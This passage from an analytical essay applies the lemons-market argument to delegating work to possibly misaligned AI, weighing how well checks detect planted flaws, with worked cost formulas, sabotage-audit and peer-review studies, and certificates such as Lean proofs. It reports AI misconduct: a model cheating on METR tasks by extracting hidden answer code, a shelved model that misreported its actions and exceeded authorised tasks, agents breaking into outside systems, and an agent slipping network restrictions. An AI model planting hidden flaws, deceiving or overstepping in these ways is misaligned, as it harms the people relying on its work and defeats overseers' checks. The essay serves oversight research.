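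The user never learns which inputs were bad. The method relies on addition having a simple structure that lets the user replace one question with another. The proofs for trained models similarly require the correct answers to roughly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear function, and most delegated work has no such pattern.

### Wentworth and Christiano on checking

Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how much people can rely on checking when they delegate. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed that made his life worse and was worth the cost of fixing. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

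One of Wentworth's examples is a sore neck from a badly placed screen. People tilt their heads without thinking and feel the pain only later, so they may not connect it with the screen. He and Christiano have also argued about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are as bad as he believes. Wentworth expects research delegated to AI to have flaws that go unnoticed in a similar way. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he says that trial and error can't help clients who don't realise that anything has gone wrong.

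If verification were generally easy, as Wentworth takes Christiano to believe, delegation would work in most fields. Several readers objected that Christiano's slogan claims only that verification is easier than generation. For example, most people can tell whether a chair is comfortable, but very few could build one. One reader said that hidden flaws in a refrigerator would count against this claim only if making a better refrigerator were easier than noticing the flaws.

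Christiano's best example is computer security. He agrees that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything. But once someone correctly identifies a problem, confirming it is usually easy. He argues that confirming problems is the task that matters if overseers have other AIs to point them out. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability whose existence is really hard to confirm.

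Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He offered jury trials as indirect evidence, since juries are notoriously unreliable even though a lawyer can point out the hole in the other side's case. Another reader objected that juries could be unreliable for other reasons.

Christiano's point about security is consistent with the lemons argument. A planted flaw may be easy to confirm once someone names it, but a misaligned AI has no reason to name it. So premise 2 is weaker if the overseer has another source of accurate hints, and largely unaffected otherwise. Even with good hints, an overseer who fixes every reported problem still doesn't know whether any remain. And in the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found, even an honest expert can't say where the error is.

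Some experimental evidence supports the claim that checking is easier than producing. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked AI models to review 89 programs they had written for security vulnerabilities, after a formal tool had proved that each program contained one. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, so they could often recognise a kind of mistake they had failed to avoid. However, they had been told what kind of flaw to look for. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, where models had to judge whether a patch worked at all, they could barely tell good patches from bad.

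The flaws in some kinds of work take much longer to find than a code review takes. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* listed supersonic airliners, zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil as ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them, and said that the problems with some ideas took decades to emerge. A reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, however, thinks people can recognise good ideas more easily than they can invent them. Otherwise, the reviewer argues, even someone who had made AI safe would be unable to convince others of it.

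### How well human reviewers detect sabotage

In the most direct test of premise 2, auditors looked for deliberate sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave them 90 minutes to examine a transcript of a research project and estimate the chance that the project contained sabotage. The median estimate was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. A sabotaged project received a higher estimate than an honest one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

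More time may have helped a little. That figure was 51% after 30 minutes and 56% after an hour, but the uncertainty is large enough that the extra time could have had no effect or even a negative one. The experiment doesn't show what auditors could do in a week, but few overseers will have a week for each piece of work if AI produces as much as Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest.

If the auditors had flagged every project they thought at least 54% likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. False alarms would be a much bigger problem if sabotage were rare. If 100 of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, auditors with the same error rates would flag 51 sabotaged projects and 3,069 honest ones, so only about 1.6% of the flagged projects would be sabotaged.

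An audit this inaccurate can be worse than none. In the example of the $100,000 program with a 2% chance of a planted flaw that costs $1 million, accepting every program is worth $78,000 on average. If software auditors did equally well, rejecting every program they flagged would avoid about half of the planted flaws but also discard 31% of the sound programs. The average value would fall to about $58,000, before paying the auditors.

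The audit can still be useful if the company has a good substitute for the programs it rejects. Suppose it gives the flagged jobs to the human team, whose work leaves it $80,000 better off. The average value is then about $82,900. That is only about $2,900 more than using the human team for everything, and the company has to pay for the AI and the audits out of that difference.

Reviewers may also miss flaws because they don't look in the right place. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI review reported an error in a paper's code that, if real, would make the core data wrong. The scientist who assessed it said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code. Missing information can be even harder to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors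 in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all deletions.

### When experts reject an AI's research

Experts can do much better when the work is openly poor and they know the subject well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

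The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, but the reviewers found that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and drawn conclusions that didn't follow. In one case the agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

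The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions by their own methods, which might have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the papers unambiguously poor, and they released reviews and other materials so that outsiders could judge.

This result counts against a strong version of premise 2, that overseers can't judge AI research at all. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the grading took days. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents also weren't hiding anything. They dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them, and a review of the logs found no significant cheating. So the experiment doesn't show whether the same experts would have found a planted flaw in a paper that looked good.

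Ordinary peer review is much less thorough. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021 the conference had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Passing such a review therefore gives an overseer little evidence that an AI's paper is sound.

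### How undetected cheating distorts an overseer's records

An overseer's estimate of what an AI can do also depends on how much of its cheating the overseer detects. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

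| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. An overseer who detected none of the cheating would have counted it all as success and arrived at the highest figure. Even the lowest figure could be too high, since it corrects only for the cheating METR noticed.

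METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR warned that if future models seem to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

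## Paying less and delegating less

An overseer who can't be sure of finding the flaws still has to decide what the AI's work is worth and which jobs to give it. Suppose sound work is worth *V*, a planted flaw that survives costs *L*, and there is a chance *q* that the AI is misaligned and has planted one. A check costs *c* and detects a planted flaw with probability *d*. On average the delegated work is then worth

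(1 − *q*)*V* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

If the AI is aligned, the overseer gets *V*. If it is misaligned and the check misses the flaw, the overseer loses *L*. If the check finds the flaw, the overseer discards the work and loses only the cost of checking.

Take the $100,000 program again, this time with a 5% chance of misalignment and a $10,000 check that finds half of all planted flaws. If a surviving flaw would cost $1 million, the program is worth

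0.95 × $100,000 − 0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $60,000

The company would pay up to $100,000 for a program it knew to be sound, so the lemon cost is $40,000. This illustrates the first prediction, that buyers pay less. If a surviving flaw would cost $10 million, the same calculation gives −$165,000, so the company should refuse the program even if it is free. That illustrates the second prediction, that buyers delegate less.

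The formula overstates the check's value because it leaves out false alarms. The sabotage auditors wrongly flagged 31% of honest projects. If the check discarded sound programs at that rate, each program would be worth about $29,000 less.

### Why a hard search costs most when the stakes are high

The work stops being worth having when the possible loss reaches

*L* = [(1 − *q*)*V* − *c*] / [*q*(1 − *d*)]

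In the example this break-even loss is $85,000 / 0.025 = $3.4 million. With a check that finds 99% of planted flaws it is $170 million, and with one that finds none it is $1.7 million. (A company whose check found nothing would stop paying for it, which would raise the limit to $1.9 million.)

The limit is inversely proportional to the share of flaws that get through. Raising detection from 0% to 50% doubles the limit. Raising it from 50% to 99% multiplies the limit by 50, because the share that gets through falls from 50% to 1%. The last step, from 98% to 99%, doubles the limit by itself.

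The next table gives the value of the program for different losses and detection rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Loss from a surviving flaw | Check finds none | Check finds half | Check finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $80,000 | $82,500 | $84,950 |
| $1 million | $35,000 | $60,000 | $84,500 |
| $10 million | −$415,000 | −$165,000 | $80,000 |
| $100 million | −$4,915,000 | −$2,415,000 | $35,000 |

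Suppose the company could manage the 99% check if flaws were easy to find, but can manage only the 50% check in practice. The difficulty of finding flaws then costs it $2,450 when a flaw would do $100,000 of damage, and $2.45 million when a flaw would do $100 million. This cost rises in proportion to the possible loss, even though the program itself is worth no more. Computational asymmetry therefore hardly matters when the possible loss is small, but it can be the deciding factor when the loss is large.

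The company must also be more confident that the AI is aligned when a flaw would cost more. With the 50% check, it can tolerate a 15% chance of misalignment if a flaw would cost $1 million, but only 1.8% at $10 million and 0.18% at $100 million. Standard alignment tests have failed to pick out models that researchers misaligned on purpose, so a company probably could not establish that the chance is as low as 0.18%.

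### Which jobs to keep back

These calculations don't imply that a wary overseer delegates a little less of everything. Suppose the company has three jobs, each of which is worth $100,000, carries the same 5% chance of misalignment, and costs the same $10,000 to check.

| Job | Loss from a flaw | Detection | Value if delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal sales dashboard | $100,000 | 50% | $82,500 |
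| Billing totals that staff can compare with bank records | $10 million | 99% | $80,000 |
| Login system | $10 million | 50% | −$165,000 |

The company should give the AI the dashboard, because a flaw there would do little harm, and the billing totals, because staff would almost certainly catch a flaw. It should give the login system to people it trusts, or ask the AI for a version that is easier to check. A flaw in the login system would do no more harm than one in the billing totals, so the only reason not to give the AI that job is that flaws there are harder to find.

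An overseer who chooses jobs this way can gain from an AI that may well be misaligned, because every job that passes the test is worth delegating on average. But the test can pass the wrong jobs if its estimates are wrong. The formula also uses the same *q* for every job, whereas a misaligned AI that understood its position would sabotage the login system and not the dashboard. A clean record on jobs like the dashboard would then be weak evidence about jobs like the login system.

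### Developers who pay for alignment

An aligned AI has no reservation price, but its developer does. Making an AI more likely to be aligned takes research, testing and sometimes delay, and a developer that pays for these has to recover the money from customers.

Suppose ten developers each sell the same number of programs. Five are careful, and their AIs have a 1% chance of being misaligned. The other five are careless, and their AIs have a 9% chance. With a $1 million loss and the 50% check, a program from a careful developer is worth $84,000 and one from a careless developer is worth $36,000. Customers who can't tell which is which will pay at most the average, $60,000.

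A careless developer can supply a program for $30,000. The five careful ones need $45,000, $50,000, $55,000, $62,000 and $70,000.

| Careful developers left | Average chance of misalignment | Most that customers will pay | Who then leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $60,000 | Those who need $62,000 and $70,000 |
| 3 | 6% | $54,000 | The one who needs $55,000 |
| 2 | 6.7% | $49,700 | The one who needs $50,000 |
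| 1 | 7.7% | $44,000 | The one who needs $45,000 |
| 0 | 9% | $36,000 | Nobody |

If customers could recognise careful developers, they would pay them up to $84,000 and all five would stay. Each of their programs would then produce a combined gain of $14,000 to $39,000 for the customer and developer. After these developers leave, the programs still on sale produce a gain of $6,000 each.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "death spiral" for AI products in general. How far the spiral goes depends on developers' costs. If all five careful developers could supply a program for $55,000, customers' first offer of $60,000 would keep them all in business. A developer under pressure is also more likely to cut its spending on alignment than to close, though customers would be no better off. Some alignment spending makes an AI better at following instructions,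 which customers notice and will pay for, so the spiral mainly threatens spending that guards against rare failures nobody sees until later.

Sellers can also move to work where buyers can see their quality. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) found a similar response among human programmers on the open-source projects of US public companies. After the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared, competent code became weaker evidence of its author's ability. Senior developers produced more code, while junior developers, who were still building their careers, created more valuable projects. Ye interprets this as junior developers shifting towards creative work that better signals ability. Careful AI developers could likewise concentrate on fields where customers can see the difference, but that would leave the work that is hardest to check to their less careful rivals.

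One recent decision runs against the spiral. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back. It was also better at complex work and less inclined to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

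In Akerlof's market the better goods disappear, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable but worse aligned model, before any customer had refused it. OpenAI could do this because its own tests exposed the problem, so the case is poor evidence about misalignment that developers can't detect, or about how much they will pay to look for it. OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If testers can recognise only some of the deception, this training could leave the rest in place.

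### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues also tested how people delegate when some of the AIs on offer are lemons. They had 330 people make 30 decisions each, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or pass it to one of ten simulated AIs. A good AI was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would get about 55% right. Each correct answer earned ten pence.

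The pool contained three, six or nine lemons. Erlei and colleagues didn't tell participants how many, but participants found out after each decision whether it was correct. A new pool appeared every round, so nobody could find a good AI and stay with it.

Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each AI, which revealed two thirds of the lemons but didn't distinguish the rest from good AIs. For the pool with nine lemons, Erlei and colleagues added a group that also saw a score for the quality of each AI's training data. With both scores, participants could identify the one good AI with certainty.

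The first two columns of figures below show the accuracy a participant could expect from delegating, calculated from the study design. The last column shows how often participants actually delegated, combining those who saw only names with those who also saw accuracy scores.

| Lemons in the pool of ten | Accuracy if choosing blind | Accuracy if choosing by score | Share of decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
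| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

Someone who is right 55% of the time alone and wants to earn as much as possible should always delegate when there are three lemons and never when there are nine. With six lemons, delegating earns more only for those who can see the scores. Participants adjusted how much they delegated in the right direction, but by much too little. They tended to overestimate the number of lemons when there were three and underestimate it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback did little to correct these estimates.

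Accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often participants delegated, but they helped participants pick better AIs. With three lemons, the scores added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions, and with six lemons about 0.8. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants who could identify the good AI with certainty delegated only 58% of their decisions, and on average got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust might explain this. Fear of lemons can't explain it, because nothing about the AIs was hidden from this group. A company may therefore make little use of AI for reasons unrelated to hidden flaws.

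The direction of the experiment's results supports the second prediction, for lemons that are common and fail openly. The experiment can't test the first, because the cost of using an AI was the same throughout. A mistake also cost a participant only ten pence. Participants learned little from these lemons even though they failed 85% of the time, and a misaligned AI that did nearly everything well would give people even less to learn from.

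### Use has grown along with distrust

Outside the laboratory, people are delegating more to AI every year, including people who say they don't trust it. More than 49,000 programmers answered the 2025 survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The company's announcement of the results, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), reports that use was rising while trust was falling. The share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. But ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it.

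Programmers whose mistakes can be very expensive gave similar answers. Solidity is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Of the 1,095 developers who answered its 2025 survey, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% said they distrusted its output. The survey highlights don't show whether developers used AI for the contracts or for safer jobs such as documentation.

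AI also writes more code than it used to. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million code changes, and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The share is far higher at some companies, such as Anthropic.

The second prediction is that people delegate less than they would if they could recognise sound work. The rise in total delegation in these figures doesn't refute it, because AI has also become cheaper to use and much more capable, which would increase delegation even among wary buyers. No one has measured how much people would delegate if they could recognise sound work.

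Spending raises the same difficulty for the first prediction. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that in June 2025 told its engineers to double their output with AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. This doesn't look like a buyer driving down the price, but $856 could already include a large discount for possible flaws if the tool saves a developer several thousand dollars' worth of work a month. A lemon cost can't be calculated from spending alone, because it is the gap between two values and spending measures neither.

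### What happened to checking

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there submit code as pull requests, which are sets of changes that someone can review before they are added to the main program. The average developer went from submitting 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the share the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as many requests to review.

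| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

This company checked less as the AI wrote more, whereas one would expect a wary buyer to check more. Suppose a review with a written comment finds half of all planted flaws and a silent approval finds none. People would then have caught about 20% of planted flaws before the change and about 10% after it. For the $100,000 program, this drop lowers the break-even loss only from $2.1 million to $1.9 million, because reviewers weren't catching many flaws even before the change.

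The AI reviewers may have made up the difference for accidental flaws. They would be less useful against planted flaws if they were copies of the model that wrote the code.

The company saw no obvious damage. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a bug fix soon afterwards than to lead to a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects. The measures would not detect a planted flaw that stayed inactive until its author chose to trigger it.

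Their data do contain one sign of extra caution. AI-labelled requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than other requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. Such delays are time the company loses because it doesn't know whether the work is good. He and colleagues warn that AI authorship may not be the cause, because the label may also go with more complicated work.

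Much of what AI writes never reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Adopting every kind of AI coding tool raised the number of code changes they recorded by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on by only 50% and finished releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still do, such as review, and estimate that AI output and human effort are such poor substitutes that even unlimited AI code would increase releases by a limited amount.

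In the formula, *c* rises when reviewers are scarce. Each extra piece of AI work takes time from the same reviewers, and some work is no longer worth checking. The shortage limits delegation even if every AI is aligned, because the overseer still has to check for accidental flaws.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. If users ignore new apps because they can't tell which ones are good, that would be a lemons problem between app makers and the public.

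Some organisations require a minimum level of checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, that require a person to review every pull request. Both organisations give security and human responsibility as reasons. By contrast, the company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

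Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Of those who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-written code, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level questions such as design and intent. This is a sensible use of limited attention if AI tools catch the small errors, but it also means people look less closely at individual lines, where an AI could hide the missing input check in the payment system. People who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

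### Why people keep delegating

Nearly all of this evidence is about poor quality, not misalignment. Stack Overflow asked programmers whether AI tools were accurate, not whether the tools might be working against them. The studies by He and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues measured output, review and use, and none of their measures separates a planted flaw from a mistake. OpenAI's decision to shelve its model is the clearest exception, since it concerned deception and unauthorised action.

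So the growth of delegation can't show that buyers have weighed the risk of planted flaws and accepted it. They may have good reasons to keep delegating, or they may be making a mistake.

The best reason to accept the work would be that misalignment is rare. If the chance is one in 1,000 instead of one in 20, the $100,000 program with the 50% check is worth accepting unless it could cause a loss of more than about $180 million, and most software could never do that much damage. Researchers have not shown that deployed models hold lasting hostile aims, so assuming a very low chance doesn't contradict the evidence, but the tests are too weak to support that assumption.

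Low stakes would also justify much of what people do. A flaw in an app that nobody uses does almost no harm. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Developers may be more careful with old code that the business depends on, but the pattern would fit equally well if AI tools worked better on modern code. He and colleagues did not measure the stakes.

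Other buyers may not realise how little their checks find. Suppose a company believes that its check finds 99% of planted flaws when it really finds half. If a flaw could cost $100 million, the company thinks the program is worth $35,000 to it, but it would actually lose $2.4 million on average. Since most programs will be fine anyway, it could make this mistake for years without finding out. Programmers know that AI makes errors, but they may not realistically judge their chance of catching a deliberate one. Participants in the lemons experiment misjudged even a risk that they could observe 30 times.

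Competition can make a risky job worth delegating even when the buyer understands the risk. The program in the earlier example was worth −$165,000, but a company that would lose $200,000 of business to faster rivals by refusing it does better to accept. Individual employees may have even less choice. He et al. mention that the online retail platform Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Programmers in such companies may use tools they distrust because refusing would be worse for them personally.

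Finally, a buyer may not bear the whole loss. Suppose a flaw would do $10 million of damage, and the company would pay a fifth of that and its customers the rest. The program is worth $95,000 − $50,000 − $10,000 = $35,000 to the company, so it accepts, while its customers lose $200,000 on average. Buyers then pay more and delegate more than they would if they had to cover all the damage.

AI agents have already harmed outsiders. Engadget lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, none of which had asked those agents to do anything. The break-ins happened during OpenAI's own work and did not involve flaws in a product it had sold, but the victims bore part of the harm from work that OpenAI had chosen to delegate. After a later incident, in which an agent slipped through a gap in its network restrictions,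 OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, delegated less to its own models for a time. Digital Trends reports that the company paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable systems wherever they could operate tools.

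## Asking for simpler work or work that can be checked

An overseer who can't search a piece of work for flaws can instead ask for work that needs less searching. This is the third prediction of the lemons argument, and it has a precise version for derivatives. In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, Zuckerman (2019) proposed requiring the seller to fill its products according to one particular pattern, and proved that the seller then gains little by choosing where the lemons go.

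### A pattern that leaves no room for a trap

In Arora and colleagues' model, the seller decides which assets supply which products. Zuckerman fixes that pattern in advance. Each product has numbered slots, and a published graph links the slots to products. The seller decides only which asset goes into which slot.

The buyer can easily compare the seller's products with the published graph. Searching an arbitrary graph for a dense subgraph may be infeasible, but mathematicians can build particular graphs and prove that they contain none.

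He uses graphs called expanders, in which any small set of assets is spread over nearly as many products as possible. Suppose each asset goes into 100 products. Any ten assets then fill 1,000 places, so they could appear in up to 1,000 different products. In a good expander they might appear in at least 950, whichever ten the seller picks. The remaining places, at most 50, can each add a second asset from the set to at most one product, so at least 900 products contain exactly one of the ten.

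In general, if each asset goes into *d* products and any ℓ assets reach at least (*d* − Δ)ℓ different products, then at least (*d* − 2Δ)ℓ products contain exactly one of them. Two placements of the same number of lemons therefore look much alike. If a good asset pays δ more than a lemon on average, then moving the lemons around changes the total value of a given tranche by at most

2Δℓδ

Without the expander, the limit is *d*ℓδ. In the example, *d* is 100 and Δ is 5, so the expander reduces the limit by 90%.

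Zuckerman splits the lemon cost into an unavoidable part, which is what lemons cost when an honest seller places them at random, and the part added by dishonest placement. For the products that pay less as defaults mount, the earlier table gave a cost of 0.001*n* with honest filling and 0.032*n* with a trap, so dishonest placement accounts for about 97% of the cost. An expander limits only this part. If every asset were a lemon, dishonest placement would add no cost, and an expander would not help the buyer.

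Random filling would be simpler, but the buyer has to know that it was really random. A seller could base the filling on a scrambled version of the current time, then try different times, or different names for the assets, until the result suited the seller. The expander comes with a proof, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on luck or on the seller's word.

A regulator could require such a pattern, but Zuckerman notes that sellers might adopt it voluntarily to attract buyers. In the earlier example, an honest seller lost 8.54% of its portfolio's value when buyers couldn't rule out a trap and 2.34% when they could. Adopting the pattern could save the seller much of the difference, and it would give up only a freedom it never meant to abuse. A dishonest seller could adopt the pattern too, but it would have little opportunity to cheat, so the buyer wouldn't need to know whether the seller was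 honest.

The proof only works when the number of lemons times the number of products each one enters is smaller than the total number of products. In the earlier market, 4,000 lemon classes each supplied 1,000 of the 100,000 products, but the proof would require each class to supply fewer than 25. Even with 20, Zuckerman's formula for the expanders that mathematicians know how to build gives a Δ of at least 35, which is larger than *d* and so guarantees nothing. Most random graphs do much better, but it appears hard to certify that a particular one does.

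### Templates for AI work

An overseer can also specify the form of an AI's work before the AI starts. Suppose the company that ordered the payment system requires the 2,000 functions to be divided into 100 modules of 20, and lets modules exchange data only through checkpoints written by its own staff. Each module has 1,140 sets of three functions, so reviewers have 114,000 sets to consider instead of 1.3 billion. At one second each, the search takes about 32 hours instead of 42 years. Reviewers also have to examine the checkpoints, and they need a tool that prevents modules from exchanging data any other way.

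Mathematicians already divide some large projects into smaller pieces. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" that lists every statement in a proof of the prime number theorem, along with the other statements each one depends on. This lets people work on one statement at a time, and anyone who finds an error can see which results it affects.

The company can also make choices itself when they don't affect how useful the program is, such as which standard libraries to use, because each choice left to the AI is another chance to set up a dangerous combination. If the company wants a choice to be random, it should make the draw itself. An AI that could repeat the draw a million times could keep an arrangement that a single fair draw would produce with a chance of about one in a million.

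Nobody has proved for software what Zuckerman proved for derivatives. His pattern spreads lemons thinly, which is safe for derivatives because one more lemon costs a tranche at most δ on average. But a single flaw can make a login check fail completely, so a software template has to keep flaws from affecting other parts of the system.

Simpler work is usually worth less, and the overseer has to decide how much value to give up. In the last section, the login system was worth −$165,000 to the company because a $10,000 check would find only half of the planted flaws. Suppose the AI could write a plainer version, worth *S* if sound, in which the same check would find 99%. With a 5% chance of misalignment and a $10 million loss from a surviving flaw, the plainer version is worth

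0.95*S* − $5,000 − $10,000

This is positive if *S* is more than about $15,800. A company with no other supplier should therefore accept a version worth only a sixth as much as the original. But if a trusted human team would leave the company $80,000 better off, the simpler version would have to be worth the full $100,000 to match the team. Asking for simpler work is therefore most useful to buyers who have no good alternative to the AI.

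### Proofs that a machine can check

A certificate is a short piece of evidence that lets a buyer confirm a property of the work with little effort. The best-developed kind is a formal proof, written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians mostly write these proofs in Lean. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the basic axioms.

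A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a misaligned AI can't get a false theorem accepted without exploiting a bug or an extra assumption. The buyer therefore doesn't have to judge whether the seller is honest.

A certificate can also save a lot of reading. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical advances with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking that the formal version matches the claims requires reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

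Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The day after the announcement, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

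The checker itself can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, mentions a recent bug that affected Lean's soundness, which is the most serious kind. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so users can check a proof with more than one. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

Formal proofs used to take too much effort for most work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that even experts find them slow and error-prone to write, but found that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex steps with a person directing it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions for verifying one's own papers, which he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

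Outside mathematics, engineers use the technique to confirm that chip designs work, and researchers in France have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

### How mathematicians received 722 AI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also sharing Lean proofs. Only some of the manuscripts had them, so the same seller was offering work both with and without certificates. About 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

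OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

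The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that the certificates worked. They came from a single error, and because about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, an error placed at random would more likely than not have landed in one of those. The better reason to trust the formal results is that a Lean proof can't contain a sign error that invalidates it.

Mathematicians treated the proofs that Lean had checked differently from those it hadn't. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. He would then have rejected the work without finding out whether it was good, as buyers do in a lemons market.

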